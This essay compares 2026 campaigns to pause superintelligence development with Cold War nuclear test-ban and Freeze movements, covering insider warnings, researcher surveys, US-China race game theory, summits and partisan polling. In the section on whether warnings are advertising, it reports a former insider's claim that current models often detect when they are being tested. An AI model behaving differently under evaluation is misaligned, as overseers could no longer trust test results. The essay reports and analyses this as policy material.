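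Far fewer employees have publicly backed a halt. Fortune named two who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who was not speaking for the company, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity." Other employees also endorsed the bill, but the drop from more than a thousand names to a handful suggests that few insiders are ready to support a ban publicly.

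### What surveys of researchers find

Surveys give conflicting impressions of how worried AI researchers are, partly because their questions differ. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

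Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk point of view. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says the survey invited about 20,000 people, so about 14 percent of them answered. If other skeptics stayed away for Dietterich's reason, the results overstate how worried AI researchers are.

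A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers to name their single biggest worry about AI, and 3 percent named existential risk. The title of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) overstates this result, because someone who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The two surveys are compatible if many researchers consider catastrophe possible but few think about it much.

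Researchers' views on the speed of AI development matter more to a pause campaign than what they fear most, and those views may have shifted. In a survey described by Tech Brew (2025), about 40 percent of respondents said developers should not build AI as quickly as possible, and 29 percent said they should. Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) that more than half of respondents to a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results do not prove a trend. "Slowing or stopping" also combines Amodei's position with PauseAI's.

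Atomic scientists disagreed about policy too, as the Chicago poll and Teller's opposition show. But Teller and Pauling both knew that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. LeCun and Hinton disagree about whether the danger exists, so politicians who don't want to act can cite LeCun, a Turing Award winner.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop superintelligence, argues that such disagreement is itself alarming. He says that if some engineers gave a bridge a 2 to 20 percent chance of collapsing and others gave it more than 90 percent, officials would close it immediately. The disagreement is a good reason for caution, and the test ban also went ahead without agreement on how many people fallout would kill. But unlike bridge inspectors, AI researchers have no standard methods for assessing the danger and no legal power to stop the work.

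### Forecasters and advisers

Much of the atomic scientists' authority came from Hiroshima. Franck's June 1945 report was a forecast too, and officials could ignore it because only insiders knew about the bomb and no one had tested it yet. Five weeks later a test in New Mexico proved the bomb worked, and by November Urey was writing for readers who had seen photographs of the ruins. Hinton and Coxon are closer to Franck's position than to Urey's. The Hugging Face break-in gave them some evidence, but much less than the New Mexico test gave the physicists.

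Secrecy made Franck's position worse. Szilard could not legally tell a newspaper what he was petitioning against. The physicist Joseph Rotblat quit the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, and agreed not to tell colleagues why. Coxon, by contrast, publicly explained his resignation the day he announced it. AI companies can still enforce confidentiality agreements, and shares give employees a financial reason to stay quiet, but these are weaker barriers than the risk of prison.

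AI dissenters have less access to decision-makers than the atomic scientists had. Killian and Wiesner worked in the White House, saw secret intelligence and had no product to sell. Today the most prominent advocates of slowing down who speak regularly to the White House are company heads such as Altman, and they want to pace development rather than pause it. Dissenting researchers mostly speak to legislators. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, held a briefing with AI experts for colleagues on September 16, but President Donald Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

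Most AI insiders who warn about the technology continue to build it. Hubinger remains at Anthropic, though Coxon said he was leaving the industry. Continuing the work can look hypocritical, and it weakens any appeal to the public to make sacrifices. But Bethe was still effective after he opposed the hydrogen bomb and then helped design it. By 1958 he knew enough about weapons for Eisenhower to trust his judgment on a test ban. An insider who understands frontier models could similarly help work out how to verify a pause, if a president asked.

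### Are the warnings advertising?

Skeptics such as Luccioni and LaCroix see warnings of catastrophe as advertising for AI companies. If that were their main purpose, we would expect the warnings to come from people who gain when AI companies become more valuable, and to avoid asking for anything that would hurt sales. "Pacing the Frontier" partly fits. It says the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, which investors might like to hear, and it does not ask those companies to give up anything now.

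Coxon's resignation fits much less well. Madison Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Coxon told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could in principle profit from excitement about AI in general, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with human lives would be an unlikely way to raise its share price.

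Marketing is also an unlikely motive for the employees who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. The bill would pause their employers' most advanced work and could send some violators to prison. The employees gave up less than Coxon did by resigning, because they kept their jobs and the bill is unlikely to pass soon. But they still risked their standing with managers and colleagues, which an advertiser would have no reason to do.

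Even a sincere warning can work as publicity. Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight," claims a salesperson could use to sell those systems. Anthropic's own warning to investors did not spoil its stock market debut.

Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he said but much weaker evidence that he is right, since people have also given up careers for mistaken beliefs. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that he worried about what competition would lead it to do later. His more modest claim that current models often detect when researchers are testing them may be the most useful to campaigners. Outside evaluators can check it, much as scientists outside the government checked official assurances about fallout by measuring strontium-90 in baby teeth.

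## How strong is the argument that a rival would not stop?

The argument is strong against one country stopping alone but weak against both stopping together. Opponents of the Nuclear Freeze used it about the Soviet Union, and the Trump administration uses it about China. Anti-nuclear campaigners responded by demanding limits on both sides, and AI campaigners can do the same. By late November 2026, the US and Chinese governments were talking about AI risks, but neither had offered to slow down.

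### The choice as a table

Suppose the United States and a rival each decide whether to stop developing a dangerous technology. The table shows how each side ranks the four possible outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each pair is the American ranking.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States stops | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

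If the rival races, the United States gets a payoff of 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. If the rival stops, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. It does better by racing in both cases, and so does the rival, so both race and get 2, even though both would prefer to stop together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is a good reason not to stop alone, but politicians who use the argument seldom mention that it is also a good reason to look for a way to stop together.

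These rankings assume that winning is worth the danger of racing, that neither side could catch the other cheating in time, and that the two are close enough that stopping would put one of them behind. They also treat each government's preferences as fixed, although Knopf found that protest changed what American governments wanted.

The rankings change if both governments think the technology could kill everyone no matter who builds it. Racing ahead alone is then no longer the best outcome for either government, so the 4s and 3s in the table swap. Each government now prefers to stop if it trusts the other to stop. It still prefers to continue if the other continues, so distrust alone can keep the race going.

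If the danger is great enough, even stopping alone makes sense. Suppose one country developing AI by itself has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, while two countries racing have a 30 percent chance. If extinction is worth 0 and surviving a tied race is worth 1, then racing is worth 0.7, and stopping alone is worth 0.9 times the value of a world the rival leads. A country should therefore stop if it thinks a rival-led world would be more than about 78 percent as good as a tied one, and race otherwise.

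The percentages are invented, but they show that the two sides need to argue about how bad a Chinese lead would be and how much racing adds to the danger. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives a reason to think racing adds a lot. Developers need time at each stage to make sure the next systems will be safe, even if AI does most of that work.

Verification helps by reducing what a country gains from cheating. If the rankings in the table are points earned each year for ten years, a country that keeps an agreement earns 30 points. A country that cheats and gets caught after one year earns 4 points, then 2 a year for nine years, or 22 in all. Cheating earns more than compliance only if it goes unnoticed for more than five years. This reasoning suits nuclear tests, because a few secret explosions would not have won the Cold War, but it suits AI less well if one year of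 secret work could give a country a permanent advantage.

A large lead also helps, since a country that is far ahead can stop for a while without falling behind.

### The Soviet threat

The first wave of protest against the bomb faded as Americans grew more afraid of the Soviet Union. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War began the next summer.

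Moscow also made peace campaigns look suspicious by sponsoring the Stockholm Appeal, a petition for a complete ban on atomic weapons that a communist-led organization launched in March 1950. Its organizers claimed hundreds of millions of signatures. The next year American prosecutors charged the Black scholar W. E. B. Du Bois and four colleagues with failing to register as foreign agents, because their group had circulated the petition. A judge acquitted them, but the case gave other Americans a reason not to sign.

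Campaigners in the second wave faced similar accusations. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd claimed that communists had infiltrated SANE. The group responded by barring communists and lost some supporters as a result. Women Strike for Peace handled the accusations better. When a House committee called its members to testify in December 1962, other members filled the hearing room with babies and bouquets, and newspapers made fun of the committee.

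Ronald Reagan learned in the 1976 Republican primary that warning of Soviet nuclear supremacy won votes, as Lovely recounts. As president, he said that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority" and that a freeze would lock it in. In November 1982 he suggested that foreign agents had helped instigate the freeze movement. An FBI report released a few months later found that the Soviet Union was trying to exploit the movement but did not control it. Solomon (2023), in *Time for a Transnational Uprising Against a Reckless Escalation*, recalls that activists got used to being called "Kremlin dupes."

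The Soviet Union was a real rival, but politicians often exaggerated its strength. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap," but by the end of 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the United States was well ahead. In 1983 a commission Reagan had appointed undercut the claim that Soviet missiles could disarm the United States in a surprise attack. Claims about a Chinese lead in AI deserve the same scrutiny, since politicians and companies can again gain from exaggerating it.

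### Answers from the peace movement

Anti-nuclear campaigners answered this argument mainly with Forsberg's demand for a mutual freeze. They needed the freeze to be mutual to win public support. In 1982 polls, a large majority of Americans favored a freeze, but most opposed one that would let the Soviet Union cheat undetected or leave it stronger.

Campaigners also showed that they were independent of Moscow. The historian E. P. Thompson, a leader of the European movement, attacked "sleepwalkers in the peace movement" who repeated the Soviet line. He considered the rulers of the communist states "ideological look-alikes" of Western leaders. His group, European Nuclear Disarmament, supported unofficial peace activists in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, whom the authorities harassed and sometimes locked up. Solomon, who debated Thompson in 1983, thought American campaigners were more likely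 to go too far the other way and encourage hostility to the Soviet Union to look respectable.

Doctors built a more official connection in 1980, when the American cardiologist Bernard Lown and the Soviet cardiologist Evgeny Chazov helped found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Chazov treated Soviet leaders, which gave the group access to them that street protesters lacked.

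The Soviet Union twice stopped testing first. It announced the earlier halt in March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests and just before the United States began one. American officials called this propaganda, with some reason, but it put pressure on President Eisenhower, who offered that August to suspend American tests. After a last round of explosions in the fall, the American, British and Soviet governments all stopped testing for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors.

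The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961 with hardly any warning, and the next month it exploded the largest bomb in history. Both sides can cite this episode. The Soviets had stopped testing, but they started again when that suited their leaders. Still, other governments detected the new tests at once, the United States resumed its own within two weeks, and the two countries signed the test ban two years later.

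Mikhail Gorbachev announced the second halt in the summer of 1985 and invited the United States to join. Solomon says a CBS correspondent used the word "propaganda" four times in the network's first evening news report on the offer. The Soviet halt lasted 19 months, during which the United States exploded 25 nuclear weapons underground. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for all but the smallest American tests if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint, then dropped the idea to avoid weakening Reagan's position before a summit. The Soviet halt gave opponents of testing a good answer to the claim that a rival would not stop, but the United States did not stop testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

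### The case for racing China

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, made the standard argument about China in June 2026, when he warned that the United States led by only six to nine months and could lose that lead by overregulating (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). When company leaders called for a slower pace in September, Sacks replied that they did not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). His reply is a fair challenge to the companies, but it is hard to square with his June warning, because if slowing down lets China catch up, a voluntary slowdown would do so too.

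Trump's statements have varied in tone more than in substance:

- On September 13, Trump played down calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins." The next day he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax," according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).
- On September 24, before meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is," as The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026) reports.
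- On October 4, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force," a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).
- In early November, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).
- On November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

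Trump seems willing to accept safety measures that barely slow AI development. A pause would slow it the most, so the softer remarks are weak evidence that he would support one. The administration also calls AI in general "super intelligence," or SI, which could confuse voters about what a ban on superintelligence would prohibit.

Dario Amodei accepts much of the race argument but draws a different conclusion. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead on safety. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going," and that he could not see how to persuade them to stop. By September he thought it was necessary to try, because "global pacing will require cooperation with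 China."

In Amodei's example, a slowdown uses up a quarter of the lead. That would be about six to ten weeks if the lead is six to nine months, as Sacks estimates, or about three weeks if it is roughly three months, the gap by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed in December. American companies may be further ahead with models they have not released, but even doubling that three-month gap would not allow the kind of pause that campaigners want.

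In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) thinks that measuring the American lead in months misses its main advantage, which is computing power. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. One leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese competitor, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The speedup is smaller than the difference in computing power because research is hard to divide among more workers. On these figures, a company could give up some of its lead to work on safety and later regain it.

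The United States' advantage in computing power would also let it use AI more. Suppose it had 9 units of computing power to China's 1, and China put half a unit into research. If the United States matched that, it would have 8.5 units left to run AI systems for the economy and the military, while China would have 0.5, a seventeenth as much. Parrack adds that a slower pace would give companies time to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, China could close much of the gap overnight.

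This is a good argument that the United States can pace its AI research without falling behind China. It is less useful to campaigners who want a one-sided pause, because Parrack assumes that American research continues at a controlled speed. If American research stopped completely while China's continued, Chinese models could eventually become so much better that having nine times as many American ones would not make up for it.

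Some critics reject the idea that a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that a government's authoritarian rule harms its own people but does not prove that it threatens other countries. That is logically correct, but China's claim to Taiwan gives Americans a more specific reason to worry. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, argues that the two countries should treat safety as a shared priority. Hyams sits on the board of the Guardrails Alliance, so this is also a campaign position.

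Supporters of a slowdown again face the charge of helping the enemy. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump against Amodei. The charge is milder than it was in 1982 because it concerns the policy's effect, not its supporters' loyalty. It is also hard to sustain against Amodei, who wants tighter limits on chip sales to China.

### What China has said and done

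China's government talks about AI safety more readily than the Trump administration does. Xi told Trump in September that AI should stay under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese account reported in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. Xi has also called for a global framework to govern AI, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security wants a system for managing AI security risks.

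Beijing reacted badly to Amodei's September essay, which asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar reaction from the Commerce Ministry. The objection is predictable, since Amodei was asking China to cooperate on a slowdown while asking Washington to hold China back.

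Since 2023, China has required companies offering chatbots to the public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. But these rules mostly control what the systems output, not how capable they may become, and under a 2025 plan, the government aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. China is also building support abroad. In July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

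None of this resembles the Soviet test halts of 1958 and 1985. If a Chinese company publicly stopped training stronger models on government orders, with outsiders allowed to check, that would answer Sacks much better than any speech by Xi.

### Three summits

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. Officials from the two countries had tried this before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

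At their second summit, in Washington that September, the leaders set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it "AI."

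Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

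The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered major operations, a much narrower commitment. Either version goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

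The competition continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

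Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban. It is encouraging that a treaty followed the hotline so soon, but the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October. The AI incidents of 2026 have led to a channel for warnings, but there is no sign yet of a treaty.

### Do Americans care about winning?

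Americans seem less worried about China than their government is. The Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the agency and NORC, a research center. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the agency she did not see why the United States had to do something just because China was doing it.

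The poll asked people to rate each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between goals. The 1982 polls suggest that people might answer differently if told that a pause would put China ahead. Campaigners could learn more from a survey that compared support for an American pause with support for a joint one. The existing poll still suggests that mentioning China will not by itself settle the question for most voters.

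### Who would a freeze lock in?

Reagan claimed that a nuclear freeze would lock in Soviet superiority, although the two arsenals were roughly equal in 1980. China could raise the same objection to a mutual AI freeze, because the United States now has better models and far more computing power. Soviet leaders rejected the Baruch Plan on similar grounds in the 1940s.

China would still gain something, because a freeze would stop the United States from getting further ahead. American negotiators could make the offer more attractive by easing chip limits or sharing the benefits of existing models, though both would be unpopular in Washington. The narrowing gap between the two countries' models makes a one-sided pause riskier for the United States, but it may also help the case for a joint freeze by bringing the countries closer to the equality that made the Nuclear Freeze seem fair.

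China has no protest movement for an AI pause that could press its government, and the authorities would probably not tolerate a national one. American campaigners can therefore press only their own government, and opponents can say that protest weakens only the United States. Opponents of the Freeze made the same complaint, because Soviet citizens could not march freely either. But the test ban shows that an authoritarian government can agree to limits without domestic protest if its leaders see an advantage.

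Protest in such countries has sometimes worked. In 1989, after Gorbachev had loosened political controls, a mass movement in Kazakhstan demanded an end to nuclear testing there, and the last test took place that October. Chinese officials moved a planned chemical plant away from the city of Xiamen after residents marched against it in 2007. Both groups were objecting to a danger near their homes, but Chinese citizens have no more of a local target in frontier AI than Americans do.

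Contact between scientists is more promising. In March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and other researchers from China and the West met in Beijing and called for "red lines" for AI, such as a ban on systems copying themselves without human approval. The Pugwash conferences brought Soviet and Western scientists together in a similar way during the Cold War. Yao and his colleagues are better placed than American protesters to explain the danger to Chinese officials.

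## Is concern about AI less partisan than the Nuclear Freeze was?

Concern about AI is only moderately partisan among voters. In a September 2026 poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Among politicians, the demand for a pause looks more partisan than the Freeze did. Sixty House Republicans voted for the Freeze in 1983, even though it had become mainly a Democratic cause by then. The main bill to pause AI comes from two progressives, and a Republican president opposes slowing down.

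### How the Freeze became a Democratic cause

The Freeze's first votes are weaker evidence of bipartisan appeal than they seem. Lovely reports that 59 percent of voters approved the 1980 proposition in western Massachusetts districts that Ronald Reagan carried, and treats this as a sign that the Freeze appealed to both parties. But Reagan won Massachusetts with only about 42 percent of the vote, because the independent John Anderson took 15 percent. If Reagan's share in those districts was similar, almost all the "yes" votes could have come from people who voted for someone else.

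The 1982 referendums are better evidence. Freeze propositions won in Montana and North Dakota, where Reagan had received about 57 and 64 percent of the vote two years earlier. Many Reagan voters must have supported them.

The Freeze began in Congress with a sponsor from each party, Democratic Senator Edward Kennedy and Republican Senator Mark Hatfield. In June 1982 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution by 26 votes to 9, with seven Republicans in favor, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. That August the full House voted 204 to 202 to replace it with a call for a freeze only after the United States and the Soviet Union had cut their arsenals deeply to equal levels. Reagan had endorsed a similar proposal (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

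Democrats gained 26 House seats in November 1982, and on May 4, 1983, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Democrats supported it 218 to 43 (84 percent in favor), and Republicans opposed it 106 to 60 (36 percent in favor). Some state delegations divided more sharply. Illinois Issues (1983) found that the Illinois delegation split along party lines with one clear exception, a Chicago Democrat who voted no.

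Supporters had accepted many amendments to get that majority. The final text let the United States keep modernizing and deploying weapons until the two countries ratified an agreement (summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*). Reagan's allies also added a clause that would cancel a freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. After more than 40 hours of debate, both sides claimed victory (Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't*).

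Reagan called the resolution "greatly improved" but said he could not responsibly support it (Reagan Library, 1983). On October 31 the Republican-controlled Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment (Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*). In 1984 every major candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination backed the Freeze, and the party put it in its platform. Voters who liked both Reagan and the Freeze now had to choose between them, and Reagan won 49 states.

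### What the Freeze gained and lost

Democratic support got the Freeze a vote in the House, which its Republican supporters could not have arranged alone. It also made the movement more threatening to the White House, because the opposing party was ready to campaign on the movement's demand. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later recalled seeing the Freeze as a partisan threat to the president's reelection.

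The House also became more willing to vote against weapons. In December 1982 it voted to remove $988 million for building the MX missile. The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* called this the first vote in memory by either chamber against a nuclear weapon and interpreted it as a response to the elections.

But many members treated the freeze resolution as an easy way to please voters. On May 24, 1983, less than three weeks after passing it, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX missile. Given the two vote totals and the House's 435 seats, at least 82 members must have voted for both. Reagan thanked "the Members of both parties" that day in another statement in the Reagan Library.

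The Freeze also became tied to the Democrats' fortunes. After Walter Mondale's defeat, Republicans could treat the election as a rejection of the Freeze. Conservative organizations had already told their members that the Freeze was a Soviet cause. College Republicans distributed a poster of Soviet troops in Red Square, and the evangelical preacher Jerry Falwell campaigned against "freeze-niks."

Republicans opposed the Freeze more than they opposed arms control itself. In 1988 the Senate approved Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. Many Republicans would probably have resisted the same treaty from a Democratic president. Similarly, an AI pause could become a Democratic cause while milder safety rules keep support in both parties.

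### What each party's voters think about AI

The Associated Press and NORC poll that asked about competition with China also has the fullest recent figures by party. Pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow.

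Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm, while Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with countries such as China. Growth and competition are the two main arguments against a pause, so a campaign with majority support in both parties could lose more Republicans than Democrats once its opponents start making them.

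Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. Twenty-three percent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Thirty-one percent approved of how President Donald Trump was handling AI, and 67 percent disapproved, according to the Associated Press.

Polls that ask about safety rather than pace find smaller differences between the parties. Gallup asked whether the government should keep safety and data security rules even if AI developed more slowly. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, asked whether they prioritized safety or innovation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked likely voters whether the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch.

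| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| The most powerful systems need an off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 |

The off-switch result probably overstates agreement. The institute asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them. The question also mentions no downside to an off switch, so few people would object. The pace question, by contrast, asks people to judge current conditions. Some Democrats may say AI is moving too fast partly because they distrust the president. If so, the 22-point gap would shrink under a Democratic president.

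Gallup's question is harder to dismiss because it mentions slower development. A December 2025 Fox News poll went further by asking registered voters about careful development versus rapid progress meant to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten still preferred careful development, with majorities across the groups the poll compared (Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

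### Support for a pause

None of those questions was about a pause. An independent poll by Quinnipiac University, released on September 30, gave adults four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose a pause, in which companies would stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 percent wanted companies to slow down.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found much higher support when it described the Sanders-Casar bill to more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams reported that 68 percent supported temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence. The two results are compatible if about four in five people who would rather slow down would accept a pause when the pollster offers nothing milder. In Congress, someone would propose a milder option.

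The Future of Life Institute (2025) found the same preference a year earlier. Nearly three-quarters of its respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, a larger share than supported an immediate pause. The small party gaps on safety rules are therefore good news for supporters of regulation, but they don't show that Republican voters would accept a pause.

### Sanders and Bannon

On September 15, 2026, left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organized the event to persuade Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). In March the institute had published 33 principles for a "pro-human" movement, including that humans must remain in charge of AI. Sanders and Bannon both called for stronger oversight, and Democratic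 Senator Elizabeth Warren supported a pause on advanced AI the day after the event (Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*).

Some conservatives had raised similar concerns earlier. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump that AI should help cure diseases, but that nobody should build autonomous machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the institute's statement against superintelligence that October. Religious conservatives often appeal to human dignity and the protection of children, while populists like Bannon distrust large technology companies and worry about workers. People can hold either view without agreeing with Sanders about the environment or taxes.

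Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, describes AI as "scrambling traditional political alliances." That is true of conference speakers, but less so of lawmakers. Bannon holds no office, whereas Hatfield chaired the Senate committee that controlled federal spending when he sponsored the Freeze. The nearest AI equivalents to Kennedy and Hatfield are probably Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. In September 2025 they proposed federal testing of advanced AI systems before release, rather than a pause.

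The coalition could also split over other policies. In June, Sanders proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to create a public wealth fund, according to Fortune. Few Republicans would vote for that. Sanders and Bannon can both support a one-sentence demand, but legislators writing a law would have to decide who runs the new agency and who pays for it.

### How environmental politics became partisan

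Most people don't have time to study policy, so they take cues from politicians they trust. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller explained that when leaders of both parties send the same message, voters in both parties tend to move in the same direction. When the leaders disagree, voters follow their own side, and those who pay close attention to politics move first because they hear the cues.

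Environmental policy in the United States shows how an issue can become partisan. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 by 73 votes to 0, and a Republican president, Richard Nixon, signed it. As late as 1997, 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans told pollsters that the effects of global warming had already begun. That year Vice President Al Gore, a Democrat, helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, and most Republican leaders opposed it. By 2008, 76 percent of Democrats and 42 percent of Republicans said the effects had begun.

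The partisan gap grew by 30 points, 24 of which came from Democrats becoming more convinced. Overall concern can therefore rise while an issue becomes partisan, and campaigners may not notice the divide until they need votes. When the House passed a bill to limit greenhouse gases in 2009, only eight Republicans supported it, and the Senate never voted on it.

An issue can become partisan even if the opposing party says little about it. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news coverage of climate change and found that messages from Democratic politicians did more than messages from Republican ones to make Republicans skeptical. If AI follows this pattern, Sanders could reduce Republican support for a pause just by being its best-known advocate.

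Many Republican voters do not seem to have taken a cue from Trump on AI yet. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy, and 42 percent were unsure. Although 73 percent of Republicans put safety first, only 42 percent thought Trump put innovation first, so many may not realize that they disagree with him. If they find out, some will think less of his AI policy, but others will probably change their minds about AI.

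### Signs of sorting

Politicians have begun to sort by party on AI. Greg Casar, who co-sponsored the superintelligence bill with Sanders, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. In September, two possible Democratic presidential candidates acted on AI within days of each other. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate it, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order speeding up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

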